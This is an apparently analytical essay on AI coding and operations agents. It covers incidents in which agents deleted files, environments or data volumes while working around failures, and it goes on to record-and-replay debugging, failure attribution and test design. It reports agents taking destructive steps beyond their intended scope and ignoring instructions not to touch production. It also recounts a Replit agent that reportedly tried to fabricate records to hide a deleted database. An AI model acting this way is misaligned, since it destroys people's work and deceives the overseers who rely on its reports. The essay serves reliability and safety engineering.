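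Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that an existing script couldn't refresh a mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another place on the disk. These junctions led to the original project, and the new script followed them and deleted what it found there.

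The agent could do this because it ran commands with write access to both the mirror and the project. Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts which files its commands can touch, but it doesn't work on Windows without an added Linux layer. In 103 seconds, the script deleted 7,332 files from the old mirror and 48,218 from the live project. The deleted files included the project's version history. Git, which kept this history, could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

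The developer learned of the loss from the agent, which wrote after the script had finished, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something." This agent stopped and reported its mistake, whereas Abdelwahab argues that agents, unlike people, tend to carry on after a mistake and make things worse. The published accounts don't mention any recovery of the files. They all derive from the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes, and nobody has independently confirmed the numbers.

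The existing deterministic script would have failed and left the old mirror in place. A human programmer could have written the same faulty replacement, since many people have made mistakes with junctions, but she might have tried it on a few folders first or shown it to a colleague. The agent wrote the replacement and executed it on the real files within a single run.

### Two cases with thinner evidence

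In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division gave its coding agent Kiro a problem to fix, and it reportedly chose to delete the environment and rebuild it. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* cites the Financial Times, whose sources said the engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention". Nobody has said publicly what the issue was.

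Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts. According to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the outage lasted 13 hours. Amazon describes the outage as a minor interruption that prompted no customer inquiries, and denies the newspaper's claim of a second incident. It now requires a second engineer to review access to production systems.

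Cloud engineers often write scripts that delete and rebuild an environment, so the action itself was ordinary. But an engineer writing such a script would have decided beforehand which environments it could safely be used on.

The other case involves Railway's own AI agent. In May 2026, a customer was trying to get a database working again after an outage. According to the customer's forum post, *AI agent replaced my data volume with* (2026), the agent replaced the volume holding 433 megabytes of data with a new, empty one. A restart script would have reattached the volume named in its settings, or stopped if it couldn't. The customer asked Railway to find and reattach the original volume, and may not have lost any data.

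A month earlier, Abdelwahab had written that this agent holds all destructive operations for the user's review. The user may have approved the swap without realising that the new volume was empty, or the software may not have classed attaching a volume as destructive, because the old one still existed. Either explanation would show how much a confirmation rule depends on the user or the software identifying the dangerous step.

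### Well-known cases that were something else

In October 2026, many news sites reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a Swedish reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) traces the story to unnamed sources in the newspaper Aftonbladet. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that a person had deleted the edit, a backup had failed and no AI was involved. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the raw footage survived. The correction spread unevenly. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives TV4's explanation in the line under the headline, but the article still tells the story of the agent.

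In the best-known earlier case, in July 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a live database after its user had told it not to touch production. It then tried to generate fake records to hide the loss, according to Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (2026). The deletion was a serious failure to follow instructions, but the account mentions no error or blocked step that led to it, so it can't be counted as a recovery.

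Several other losses were plain mistakes about the environment:

- In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 gave a database tool the address of a live database as its scratch space, which the tool empties before use. This reset all 22 tables. Backups and other sources held most of the contents, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*.
- In December 2025, Claude Code ran a command to delete three project folders that also listed the user's entire home directory, as Willison (2025) records.
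- A month before, Claude Code had created a folder whose name was a tilde, the symbol that the command line reads as the home directory. When it tried to remove the folder, it deleted the home directory instead, according to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*. This one is borderline, because the agent was cleaning up its own earlier error.

A recovery that causes damage isn't always clearly distinct from a mistake about the environment. The agent in the mirror case was certainly mistaken about its environment, and so was the PocketOS agent if it did think it was deleting a staging volume. But both agents took the dangerous step because their first approach had failed, and a team that studies only the mistake would miss why they were deleting anything.

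### Ordinary access-control failures?

Many engineers and companies see nothing new in these incidents. They argue that somebody gave a program more access than it needed, and the program used it. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* reports that Amazon blamed the Kiro outage on a misconfigured role and said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Cosgrove's TechRadar opinion piece makes the same argument in its title, *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* (2026).

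One way to test this view is to ask whether three ordinary safeguards would have prevented each loss, whatever the agent chose to do.

| Case | Narrower access | Separate backup | Confirmation by a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PocketOS | Yes, if the token could not delete live storage | Saved the data, but not the weekend's bookings service | Yes, if the agent could not confirm for itself |
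| 48,000 files | Yes, if the agent could write only to the mirror | Yes, up to the date of the last copy | Doubtful: the request would have been to delete an old mirror |
| Kiro | Yes, if its role could not delete the environment | No, because rebuilding still takes time | Probably |
| Railway's empty volume | Yes, but this would also have blocked some real repairs | Yes, if the old volume still existed | Only if the user noticed that the new volume was empty |

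Narrower access is the best safeguard here, which supports the access-control view. Backups limit the damage but don't prevent an outage, and they don't cover every kind of data loss. The thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* describes a customer who later asked Railway for the same kind of rescue after someone had deleted data inside a database. The reply was that Railway's snapshots covered deleted volumes and that this was a very different situation. Written instructions did worst. The PocketOS agent had been told not to run destructive commands unless asked, and Claude Code had been told to leave the original project alone.

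Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* replies to Amazon that a person could have made the same error, but an agent made it. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why the difference matters. It matters because scripts and agents can differ in how much of their access they use. A script that updates web domains calls only the domain functions, even if its token could also delete every disk the company owns. Avižienis and colleagues would call the excess permission a dormant fault, and it can stay dormant as long as only scripts use the token. An agent looking for a way around an error may try anything the token allows.

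A reviewer also cannot list an agent's possible action sequences in advance. An agent that can take 20 different actions has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible five-step sequences, even before counting the different arguments each action can take. A five-step script specifies only one sequence, so a reviewer can read it.

In some of these sequences, each step is permitted and only the combination does harm. Cloud Security Alliance's *Toxic Combinations* describes a hypothetical finance agent preparing a briefing for executives. The agent is allowed to read confidential deal documents, search the web and write to a shared workspace. It finds a public rumour about an acquisition, compares it with the internal figures and puts the summary in the shared workspace, where people without clearance can read it. No single permission was a mistake. A rule against moving confidential data into shared spaces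 would have prevented the leak, but that kind of access control is much more demanding than giving each program the right role.

So access control is the right place to look for prevention, but "ordinary" understates the change. Companies could tolerate broad permissions when the programs that held them used only a small, fixed part of them. Abdelwahab makes a similar point about Railway's API, which was built for scripts that do exactly what someone wrote. An agent that replaces such a script might use any of the permissions the script never used, and the company may not know which ones it has granted.

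### What incident collections can show

Several organisations collect incidents like these and report very different totals. The security company Cyera searched 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents and verified 344 cases of what it calls agent-inflicted damage. Its best-known figure is 188. The summary of Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* defines this as the number of cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, while NHI Mgmt Group's *Agent-inflicted damage is reshaping enterprise AI governance* describes it as the number of cases of direct harm to an organisation. StackGen, which sells an operations platform, searched almost 180,000 public records and found at least nine documented cases of agents wiping data or destroying live systems, according to Channel Dive.

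The two counts are compatible because Cyera's wider collection also includes exposed secrets, runaway spending and silently corrupted data, and it isn't limited to cases in which an agent was responding to an obstacle. Both companies also have something to sell. Cyera's account of the Replit case is part of a series of posts written for the launch of its product Agent Guardian. This gives the company a reason to define damage broadly, though it doesn't make the cases false.

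Much of the raw material is self-reported by angry users and by vendors facing criticism. The collections also copy from the press. The PocketOS entry in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing is based on news reports and qualifies its claims with "reportedly". A wrong first report can therefore appear in several databases and seem independently confirmed. Some reports turn out to be wrong when the user investigates further. One developer who had blamed Claude Code for repeatedly wiping unsaved work traced the fault to one of their own tools.

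The largest gap is that nobody counts the recoveries that worked. An agent that gets past an expired login or a missing folder and finishes its job doesn't produce an incident report. If all 188 of Cyera's cases were failed recoveries, and agents had improvised one million recoveries over the same period, about one in 5,300 would have caused recorded damage. With 100 million recoveries, the rate would be about one in 530,000. The collection is equally consistent with both rates, and it doesn't compare these cases with the databases that people and scripts delete.

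A survey by the research firm EMA found that 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope, according to *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026). That suggests such behaviour is far more common than the incident lists imply. Surveys have a different weakness from those lists, though, because acting out of scope may do no harm and companies may disagree about what the scope was.

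Incident collections are good evidence that a kind of failure can happen, and a detailed case can show which safeguard was missing. But they heavily overrepresent failures that people notice, such as a deleted database, which someone will spot within minutes. They may never include a less obvious error, such as an invoice with the wrong month.

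## Debugging a failure that does not repeat

Suppose the accounts department discovers in May that the invoice agent booked a March invoice under April. With the old script, an engineer would have reproduced the failure, found its cause, fixed it and confirmed the fix. All four steps depended on the script doing the same thing every time. Now she runs the agent on the supplier's file in a test system and gets the correct month. If the agent picks the wrong month in 1 run of 20, ten reruns will all give the correct month about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

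*The Bug You Can't Reproduce Because the Model Picked a Different Token*, a post on the blog tianpan.co, warns that engineers facing such a failure close the ticket as "cannot reproduce" while the bug goes on affecting users. It recommends treating the failure rate as the bug. An engineer who has all the inputs to the failed run can't repeat the exact failure at will, but she can run the agent many times from those inputs and count how often it fails.

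In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agent failures recur. They gave 200 web tasks to three multi-agent systems and collected 536 failed runs. They then restarted each failed task from the beginning three times. The same failure recurred in 68% of attempts, but only 41% of the failures recurred in all three, even though the model ran at temperature zero. These systems failed on almost nine tasks in ten, so a failure in a job that usually succeeds will probably recur much less often.

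### Recording a run and playing it back

The engineer can still see exactly what happened in the failed run if the harness recorded it. Record and replay, an old debugging technique, stores everything that enters a program from outside and gives a later execution the stored values in place of live ones. It suits agents because the harness is ordinary code, and nearly everything that varies reaches it through model calls, tool calls, the clock and the random-number generator.

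| What to store | Why |
| --- | --- |
| The full text of every prompt, as sent | The template may have changed since, and the inserted date or documents certainly may have |
| Temperature, seed, other settings and the list of tools | Without them, new samples come from a different distribution |
| The exact model version | The provider may have put a new model behind the same name |
| The model's outputs, including its tool calls | They stand in for the model during replay |
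| Tool results, including errors and timeouts | The database has moved on, and a failed call may be what led the agent astray |
| Times and random numbers used by the harness | Both can change a prompt or a tool call |

The harness can then send every such call through one function:

```
def call(kind, request):
    i = next_position()
    if recording:
        result = live(kind, request)
        log.save(i, kind, request, result)
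        return result
    if i < branch_at:
        old = log.load(i)
        if (old.kind, old.request) != (kind, request):
            stop("replay no longer matches at call", i)
        return old.result
    return live(kind, request)
```

For a full replay, the engineer sets `branch_at` beyond the end of the log. The harness runs again from the start, but each request gets its stored answer, so she can pause before any step and inspect the agent's input. A full replay doesn't call a model or change a database. If she sets `branch_at` to 12, the answers to calls 0 to 11 come from the log and the remaining calls are live.

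The comparison in the middle catches changes that would make the stored answer wrong. Luan and colleagues built a replay tool that makes the same check. It returns a stored result only if the new request matches the recorded one, and otherwise stops. Replaying each run up to the step that human annotators had marked as the failure raised the reproduction rate from 68% to 81%. The gain was about 10 percentage points when the tool could reuse two or three recorded events, and 26 points when it could reuse nine or more.

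Replay could not reproduce every failure because the marked step and everything after it ran live. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but refused the same request during the replay because it had received too many requests. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and a check of 72 of its judgements found five clear mistakes, all of which made reproduction look rarer than it was.

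### Resuming and branching from checkpoints

Some companies already have much of this machinery in durable execution systems such as Temporal and DBOS, which save the result of every completed step to a database so that a long job can survive a crash. Suppose the invoice agent's server fails after step 6. On restart, the system runs the harness code again, supplies the saved results of the first six steps so that the agent doesn't make those decisions again, and continues live from the seventh. This works only if the code between the steps is deterministic. If the server crashes after a step runs but before its result is saved, the step can also happen twice, so payments still need the numbered messages that distributed systems have long used.

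DBOS's *AI Agents Do Weird Things (and what to do about it)* proposes using the same checkpoints for debugging. A developer forks a run by copying its checkpoints up to the step before the misbehaviour, then changes the faulty step and starts the copy from there. This saves time and tokens because the earlier steps don't have to be rerun. The company, which sells such a system, also says that forking lets developers reproduce the misbehaviour. Forking does recreate the situation that led to it, but the model makes its next choice again and may choose correctly.

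The same limit applies to every form of replay. A recording shows what the model wrote in response to one particular prompt. Once the engineer adds "ask if a date is ambiguous" to the agent's instructions, every later prompt is different, and the stored outputs no longer apply. She has to branch from the checkpoint with live model calls, and repeat this many times because the results vary. If the provider has withdrawn the model, she can still replay the old run but can no longer branch from it with the same model.

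### When the restored state is subtly wrong

A live branch needs a working environment as well as a conversation. The tools need the database, files and logins as they were just before the branch, in a copy where the agent can do no harm. Restoring that state is harder than one might expect.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots of 24 states in a simulated environment whose tools failed at random. They continued from each snapshot with a fixed program instead of a model, so that the program could not cause any variation. Five restored copies of each state always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the random-number generator's position. When the researchers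 saved that too, the copies matched the original run in all 24 states. Comparing the restored copies only with each other would not have revealed the fault.

Whether a replay counts as faithful also depends on what one compares. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, the set of simulated phone apps. They required the printed output, database changes and test results to match the original. With the recorded settings, 42 of the 71 runs passed. When they also reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 passed. Most of the difference came from printed login tokens with different expiry times. When they compared only databases and test results, 66 runs passed with the recorded settings and 70 with the added resets.

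Ignoring the login tokens would not always be safe, though. In one run that passed every check, the original settings produced 20 different tokens, while resetting the generator produced the same token each time. A follow-up program logged out with the latest token, which cancels it, and then tried to use the first. The first token still worked in the restored run with 20 different tokens, but was refused in the one that repeated a single token. An agent branching from the run with the repeated token would have met a login error that could not be predicted from the database.

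### Storage, privacy and hidden reasoning

Recording a run takes little time or storage. In small simulated agents, the replay tool described in *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) added 23 millionths of a second and at most 1.44 kilobytes of storage per recorded call. *Deterministic Replay*, another tianpan.co post, estimates 100 to 200 kilobytes for a ten-step run with realistic prompts.

Storing every prompt in full takes a lot of space in long runs, because each prompt repeats the whole conversation so far. If every step adds 5 kilobytes, the full prompts of a 200-step run take about 100 megabytes, while storing each addition once takes 1 megabyte. It is also better to store large documents once and keep only a reference in each record.

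Privacy is the bigger problem. A complete recording of the invoice agent contains bank details, correspondence and perhaps a password that a tool returned. Chawla and Koul's tool removes secrets before writing to disk, but this makes later experiments less exact, because a live branch from a redacted record gives the model a slightly different prompt. A company may therefore want to keep full recordings briefly, with restricted access, and redacted ones for longer, as far as its legal duties to keep logs allow.

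The record may also lack the model's reasoning. Many providers return only the answer and the tool calls, perhaps with a summary of the reasoning. A full replay doesn't need the missing text, because the harness never received it. But if the provider's server kept that reasoning in the model's context during the original run, a branch that starts from the visible text alone may behave differently.

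Missing reasoning also makes it harder to find the mistake. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 to find the faulty step in 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. The models found it in 56% to 59% of the runs when they could read the agent's reasoning, and in only 11% to 15% when they could not. The true effect of hiding the reasoning may be smaller, because researchers had inserted one error into each run, and much of the evidence of it was in the reasoning.

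### Which step was to blame?

The import script stopped at the line it could not parse, so its error message showed where to look. In the agent's run, the only visible error came from the insert tool and concerned the date format, and the agent dealt with it. The harmful decision came later, when the agent looked at the other rows instead of the supplier's earlier invoices, and nothing seemed wrong until May. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes this as typical of agents, in which the consequences of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later.

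Researchers have tried to automate the search for a failure's cause. The Who&When dataset, which Shaokun Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, contains failed runs of multi-agent systems, labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. They define the decisive step as the earliest one where correcting that step alone would have made the run succeed. They reported accuracies of 25.5% on one part of the dataset and 8.8% on the other in identifying this step. *AgenTracer* later trained a small model for this task that beat much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18%.

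A successor, *Who&When Pro*, does not rely on human judgement for its labels. Its makers replayed a successful run up to some step, inserted one error and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the dataset, they kept only the cases where the error turned success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. The 311 text-game runs that Xu and Gao used are a small and unusual part of this collection. They all come from one agent system, and only two of the collection's eight text-based systems record the agent's reasoning. The scores of 56% to 59% may therefore not hold for the other runs.

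The scores are also hard to interpret because inserted errors tend to be recognisable. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-counting program that looked at each step by itself, and it identified the step with the inserted error in all 311 text-game runs. On a different dataset, the same kind of program found 66% of the inserted errors but only 20% of the failures that agents had produced by themselves. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the natural failures. The score on natural failures is the better guide for an engineer with a real bug.

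Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that an even simpler shortcut, always blaming the last step, was right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests. They then used replay to check 596 failed customer-service runs for a step after which success had become impossible, and found one in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had given up while it could still have finished the job, and the label marked the point where it gave up by convention. On those 66 runs, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

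A failure may have no single decisive step, or several. Three trained annotators each picked the earliest step worth correcting in the runs of Luan and colleagues, and all three chose the same step in 74% of cases. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have more than one plausible cause, and that earlier studies reported poor scores largely because their benchmarks allow only one.

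The fault may lie in the code between the model and the tool rather than in the agent's decisions. A tool call passes through several pieces of this code, and any of them can alter it. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026), a model acting as judge read the records of 102 failures and attributed 97 to the language model. Human labelers apparently traced 56 to the surrounding code. Before rewriting any instructions, the engineer should compare what the model sent with what the tool received.

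### Measuring a step's effect by running on from it

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody can establish why an agent failed by reading the transcript, because a reader can't distinguish what caused the failure from what merely happened alongside it. They say that establishing the cause requires restoring the state, changing only the suspected cause and running the agent again.

The simplest version varies only the starting point. Let qₜ be the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues live from the state just before step *t*. The engineer estimates qₜ as the fraction of, say, 20 continuations that succeed. The effect of the agent's step *t* is then qₜ₊₁ − qₜ.

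Suppose the wrong invoice came from a run of eight steps. Resuming the run from just before step 1, 2, 3 or 4 gives the right month about 19 times in 20, but resuming from just before step 5 gives it only 9 times in 20. Step 4, where the agent decided to check only the other rows, therefore lowered the chance of success by about 50 percentage points. No run succeeds when resumed from just before step 8, after the agent has inserted the row under April and checked the totals.

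These estimates are rough. The standard error of a measured success rate is √(q(1 − q)/k) for *k* continuations, which is 11 percentage points for 20 continuations when q is one half, and 22 points for five. Twenty continuations from every step of a 66-step run would require 1,320 partial runs. If the chance of success drops only once, the engineer can start in the middle and keep halving the range, which takes about seven checkpoints. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) instead trains a predictor to pick out the steps worth replaying. On kinds of runs it had not seen before, its top five picks included 93% of the steps it was meant to find. But the predictor learned from a fixed rule for what counts as an important step, so the figure doesn't show how well it would predict the results of live continuations.

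Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used branching to test 13 leading models as debuggers. Smaller models had failed 62 tasks in the simulated back office of an online shop. Each debugging model read a failed run, chose one step and proposed a different action for it. The test software restored the state before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue from there, five times. As a control, it repeated the agent's original action and let the agent continue, again five times. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

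As a control, the software picked a step at random, repeated the agent's own action there, and let the run continue. Of these continuations, 28% succeeded, although every recorded run had failed. Without the control, a useless diagnosis would have received credit for those successes.

Grok 4.7 had the highest score, 51 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra scored 43, and Claude Fable 5.1, which ran below its highest reasoning setting, scored 36. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In one task, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and confirm this by email. The recorded run failed only because of the email.

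| Debugging model | Proposed change | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.7, GPT-6 Astra and five others | Step 43: send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Luna | Step 43: send a different email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Step 34: look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
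| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Step 34: look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Step 42: refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Two different changes, nine steps apart, made the agent succeed more often, so a benchmark with one correct answer would have marked one of them wrong. The control runs also show a weakness of the halving method. With the original actions, success rose from 0 of 5 runs after step 34 to 3 of 5 after step 42, probably because the recorded run had issued the refunds correctly by then. It fell to 1 of 5 after the email. With five runs at each point, some of this may be chance.

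Canale and Soulis included only failures that recurred in at least two of three fresh attempts and that the agent rarely overcame when restarted. A bug that appears in 1 run of 20 would almost never have qualified. To debug one like that, an engineer needs a recording of the run in which it occurred.

### Repairs that are only lucky reruns

Many automatic repair methods tell the agent that it failed and let it try the whole task again. Luan and colleagues compared two of these with a plain restart that gave the agent no feedback. Within three attempts, the plain restart succeeded on 6.9% of the 536 failures. Asking the agent to reflect on its mistakes succeeded on 4.3%, and adding a separate critic on 3.7%. The feedback evidently didn't help, and the successes look like luck.

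The same randomness can make a successful run fail when it is repeated. The team repeated 54 successful runs three times each with nothing changed, and in 39 cases at least one repeat failed. An engineer who had changed the instructions before the repeats would probably have blamed the failure on her change.

An answer can pass the test even when the fault has not been repaired. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but the web pages the agents retrieved did not contain the data. With the two feedback methods, the agents reported that they could not determine the rate. After a plain restart, they gave the correct answer, 30%, and the test recorded a repair, although they said they were relying on general historical patterns.

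A more targeted method looked for suspicious behaviour during the run, went back to that point and gave the agent an instruction that matched the problem. With a single attempt, it succeeded on 20.2% of the failures, compared with 3.7% for a single attempt at a random step without the diagnosis. The method changed both the step and the instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

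A repair in ordinary code is much easier to judge than one in the agent's instructions. Chawla and Koul give the example of a trading agent that misread a request for about $1,000 of stock as 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The repair was a limit in the order tool. To test it, they replayed the model's recorded mistake and ran live only the tool and the steps after it. In every run, the old tool placed the order and the new one refused it. This proves that the limit stops that order, but not that the agent will misread fewer requests.

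### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the engineer has instead added an instruction to ask about ambiguous dates, and now runs the agent ten times on the supplier's file without an error. She would get this result 60% of the time even if the instruction made no difference, so it is hardly any evidence that the instruction works.

If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. She wants this chance to be at most 5% if the bug is still as frequent as before:

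(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For *p* = 0.05, this is 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, so she needs 59 clean runs. For *p* = 0.01, she needs 299. For small *p*, the number is approximately 3/*p*. If one run fails, she can make another repair and start again, unless she planned from the beginning for a longer test that tolerates one failure.

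| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with at most one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 4,742 |

"95% confidence" means that an agent that still fails at that rate would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that the agent is 95% likely to be fixed. The engineer must also choose the number of runs beforehand. If she keeps changing the instructions and repeating the test until something passes, a useless change will eventually get through.

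The runs must also resemble the real work. Fifty-nine runs on one file bound the failure rate for that file, but the next supplier's file may be harder. Runs in the same minute on the same server may share a slow database or a temporary fault, so they provide less information than 59 independent runs.

Branching from a checkpoint can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose 10% of runs check only the other rows, and half of those then choose April, so 5% of all runs fail. To bring the overall rate below 1%, the engineer needs fewer than 10% of the runs that check only the other rows to fail. She can show this with 29 failure-free continuations from a checkpoint after that check, instead of 299 complete runs. This assumes that the 10% figure is right, that the new instruction doesn't change it, and that only these runs can fail this way.

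A strict test also rejects many good repairs. If the new instruction cuts the failure rate from 5% to 1%, the agent has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 runs. The agent would pass 95% of the time only if its true failure rate were below about 1 in 1,150.

### Regression tests and release gates

In conventional development, a team may release a new version when every test in the suite passes. This rule stops working when the tests run a live agent. If an agent succeeds at each of 200 tasks 99% of the time, it will pass all 200 in only 13% of runs, so the team would block most releases even if the agent had not changed.

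Software teams had a mild form of this problem long before agents. They call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, for example because it depends on a slow network or on the order the tests run in. They commonly rerun a flaky test a few times and accept a single pass, move it to a separate list that doesn't block releases, or remove the source of variation by giving the test a fixed clock and a simulated network.

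Rerunning made some sense when the fault was usually in the test or its environment, though it also let through some real Heisenbugs. With an agent, the product itself varies. If a test gets three chances to pass, an agent that fails 1 run in 20 will pass 7,999 times out of 8,000, and one that fails half its runs will still pass 87.5% of the time. The separate list is no better, because it would eventually contain every test that calls the model.

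The third remedy also works well for the harness and the tools, with recordings in place of the simulated network. Chawla and Koul turned six simulated incidents, including the share order, into tests that replay the model's first decision and run the tool live. They then checked the tests by making 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The tests caught 51, including every change that let the harmful action through again. Most of the missed changes were in code that the recorded input never reached, so a test built from one incident covers only a small part of a tool. Tests that also replayed the tool's result caught none, because the changed code never ran. Temporal offers similar tests, which run changed workflow code against the recorded history of an earlier job.

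A replay test makes no model calls and takes milliseconds, so a team can run it after every code change. To test the agent's own decisions, the team has to replace "all tests pass" with a permitted failure rate and a number of runs, both set according to the harm each failure would do. The team might tolerate a clumsy message to a supplier in 5% of runs, and would need 59 runs without one to show that the rate is below that limit. It might have to keep payments to the wrong account below 0.1% of runs, which would take 2,995 runs without a failure to show.

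Comparing two versions takes even more runs than checking one against a limit. If the old version fails 5% of the time and the new one 10%, the team needs about 435 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With only 20 runs of each, the team will often release the worse version.

The sampled tests also have to run even when the company has changed nothing. If the provider replaces the model, every replay test will still pass, because the replay supplies the old model's answers.

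## Limiting what the agent is free to decide

A team can avoid some of this testing by leaving fewer decisions to the model and more to ordinary code. But ordinary code can't handle situations its author didn't foresee, and handling them is often the reason for using an agent.

### Four designs for the invoice job

*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), which describes a system that assigns customs codes to goods, places agent designs on a scale of how much planning they leave to the model. The table applies a similar scale to the invoice import.

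| Design | What the model decides during the run | What repeats | What the job can't cope with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free agent | Every step, using any tool or access it can find | Nothing for certain | Very little: it can search old invoices, write to the supplier or get the file elsewhere |
| Agent with restricted tools | Which permitted tool to call next, and with what arguments | The list of possible actions, but not their order | Problems that need a tool it doesn't have |
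| Fixed sequence with model calls inside | The answers to set questions, such as whether the day or the month comes first | The steps and their order | A file that doesn't fit the steps, such as a scanned letter |
| Code that a model wrote beforehand | Nothing | Everything, apart from old sources of variation such as thread timing | Any format the code doesn't recognise |

Taking tools away can prevent good recoveries as well as bad ones. If the company blocks database queries to protect its data, the agent can no longer look up the supplier's past invoices, which is how it found the right month in the earlier example.

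In a fixed sequence, ordinary code would read each row and try to parse the date. If that failed, it would send the model the supplier's recent invoices and ask it to answer "day first", "month first" or "unclear". The code would then convert every row the same way, or set the file aside. The model might still answer differently from one night to the next, but it couldn't skip a row or invent a date.

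The customs system's steps follow the chapters, headings and subheadings of the tariff, and the model can correct its work only within the current step. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) proposes a looser design, in which code controls the order of steps but can call further functions when a model judges that a task needs more work, so the steps can again differ between runs.

Leaving fewer decisions to the model also reduces token use. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) estimates that a job takes 10,000 to 50,000 tokens with an agent working between fixed checkpoints, 1,000 to 5,000 with structured steps and a few model calls, and none with plain code. It rates the three approaches as about 50%, 90% and 100% deterministic, though these percentages look like rough labels rather than measurements.

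### What a fixed order gains and loses

*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) compares a fixed sequence of steps with an agent that chooses its own. Models translated a standard suite of 382 programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. Both conditions used the same models, prompts and tools, and differed only in whether code or the model chose the next step, when to retry and when to stop.

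The table gives the share of runs whose translation passed every test. It also gives a worst-case accuracy, calculated by taking the share of test cases with the right output in each run and finding the 5th percentile across repeated runs.

| Model | Passed every test, fixed order | Passed every test, model in control | Worst case, fixed order | Worst case, model in control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
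| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.2% | 91.8% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 91.0% | 93.7% | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 87.2% | 90.6% | 95.1% | 94.1% |

The fixed order was better in the worst cases, but by at most one percentage point, and it failed to produce a fully working program 1.2 to 1.4 times as often as the free agent. Lwin and Kumar conclude that a fixed order doesn't reduce translation quality. That seems too generous, because most companies need a program that passes all its tests. The free agent's extra successes are a fair measure of how much adaptability helped on this job.

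The savings were much larger, with the fixed order using up to 3.5 times fewer tokens. For programs that handle sequential files, a successful translation cost about $40, compared with more than $140 when the model was in control. A team could spend part of the difference on a second attempt, which would probably make up for the lower success rate unless the same programs failed every time.

A fixed order suits translation because engineers know the stages beforehand and can test the result. Lwin and Kumar expect model control to do better on exploratory work, where engineers don't know the stages beforehand and can't test the result.

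### A harness that enforced the plan

In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage measured how much a harness can increase exact repetition on two tasks. One was to calculate expected credit losses on 12 loans, four of them deliberately invalid, and the other was to classify ten contract clauses by fixed keyword rules. Each task had four steps in a set order, such as load, validate, calculate and report. Two small open models did each task 100 times in each condition.

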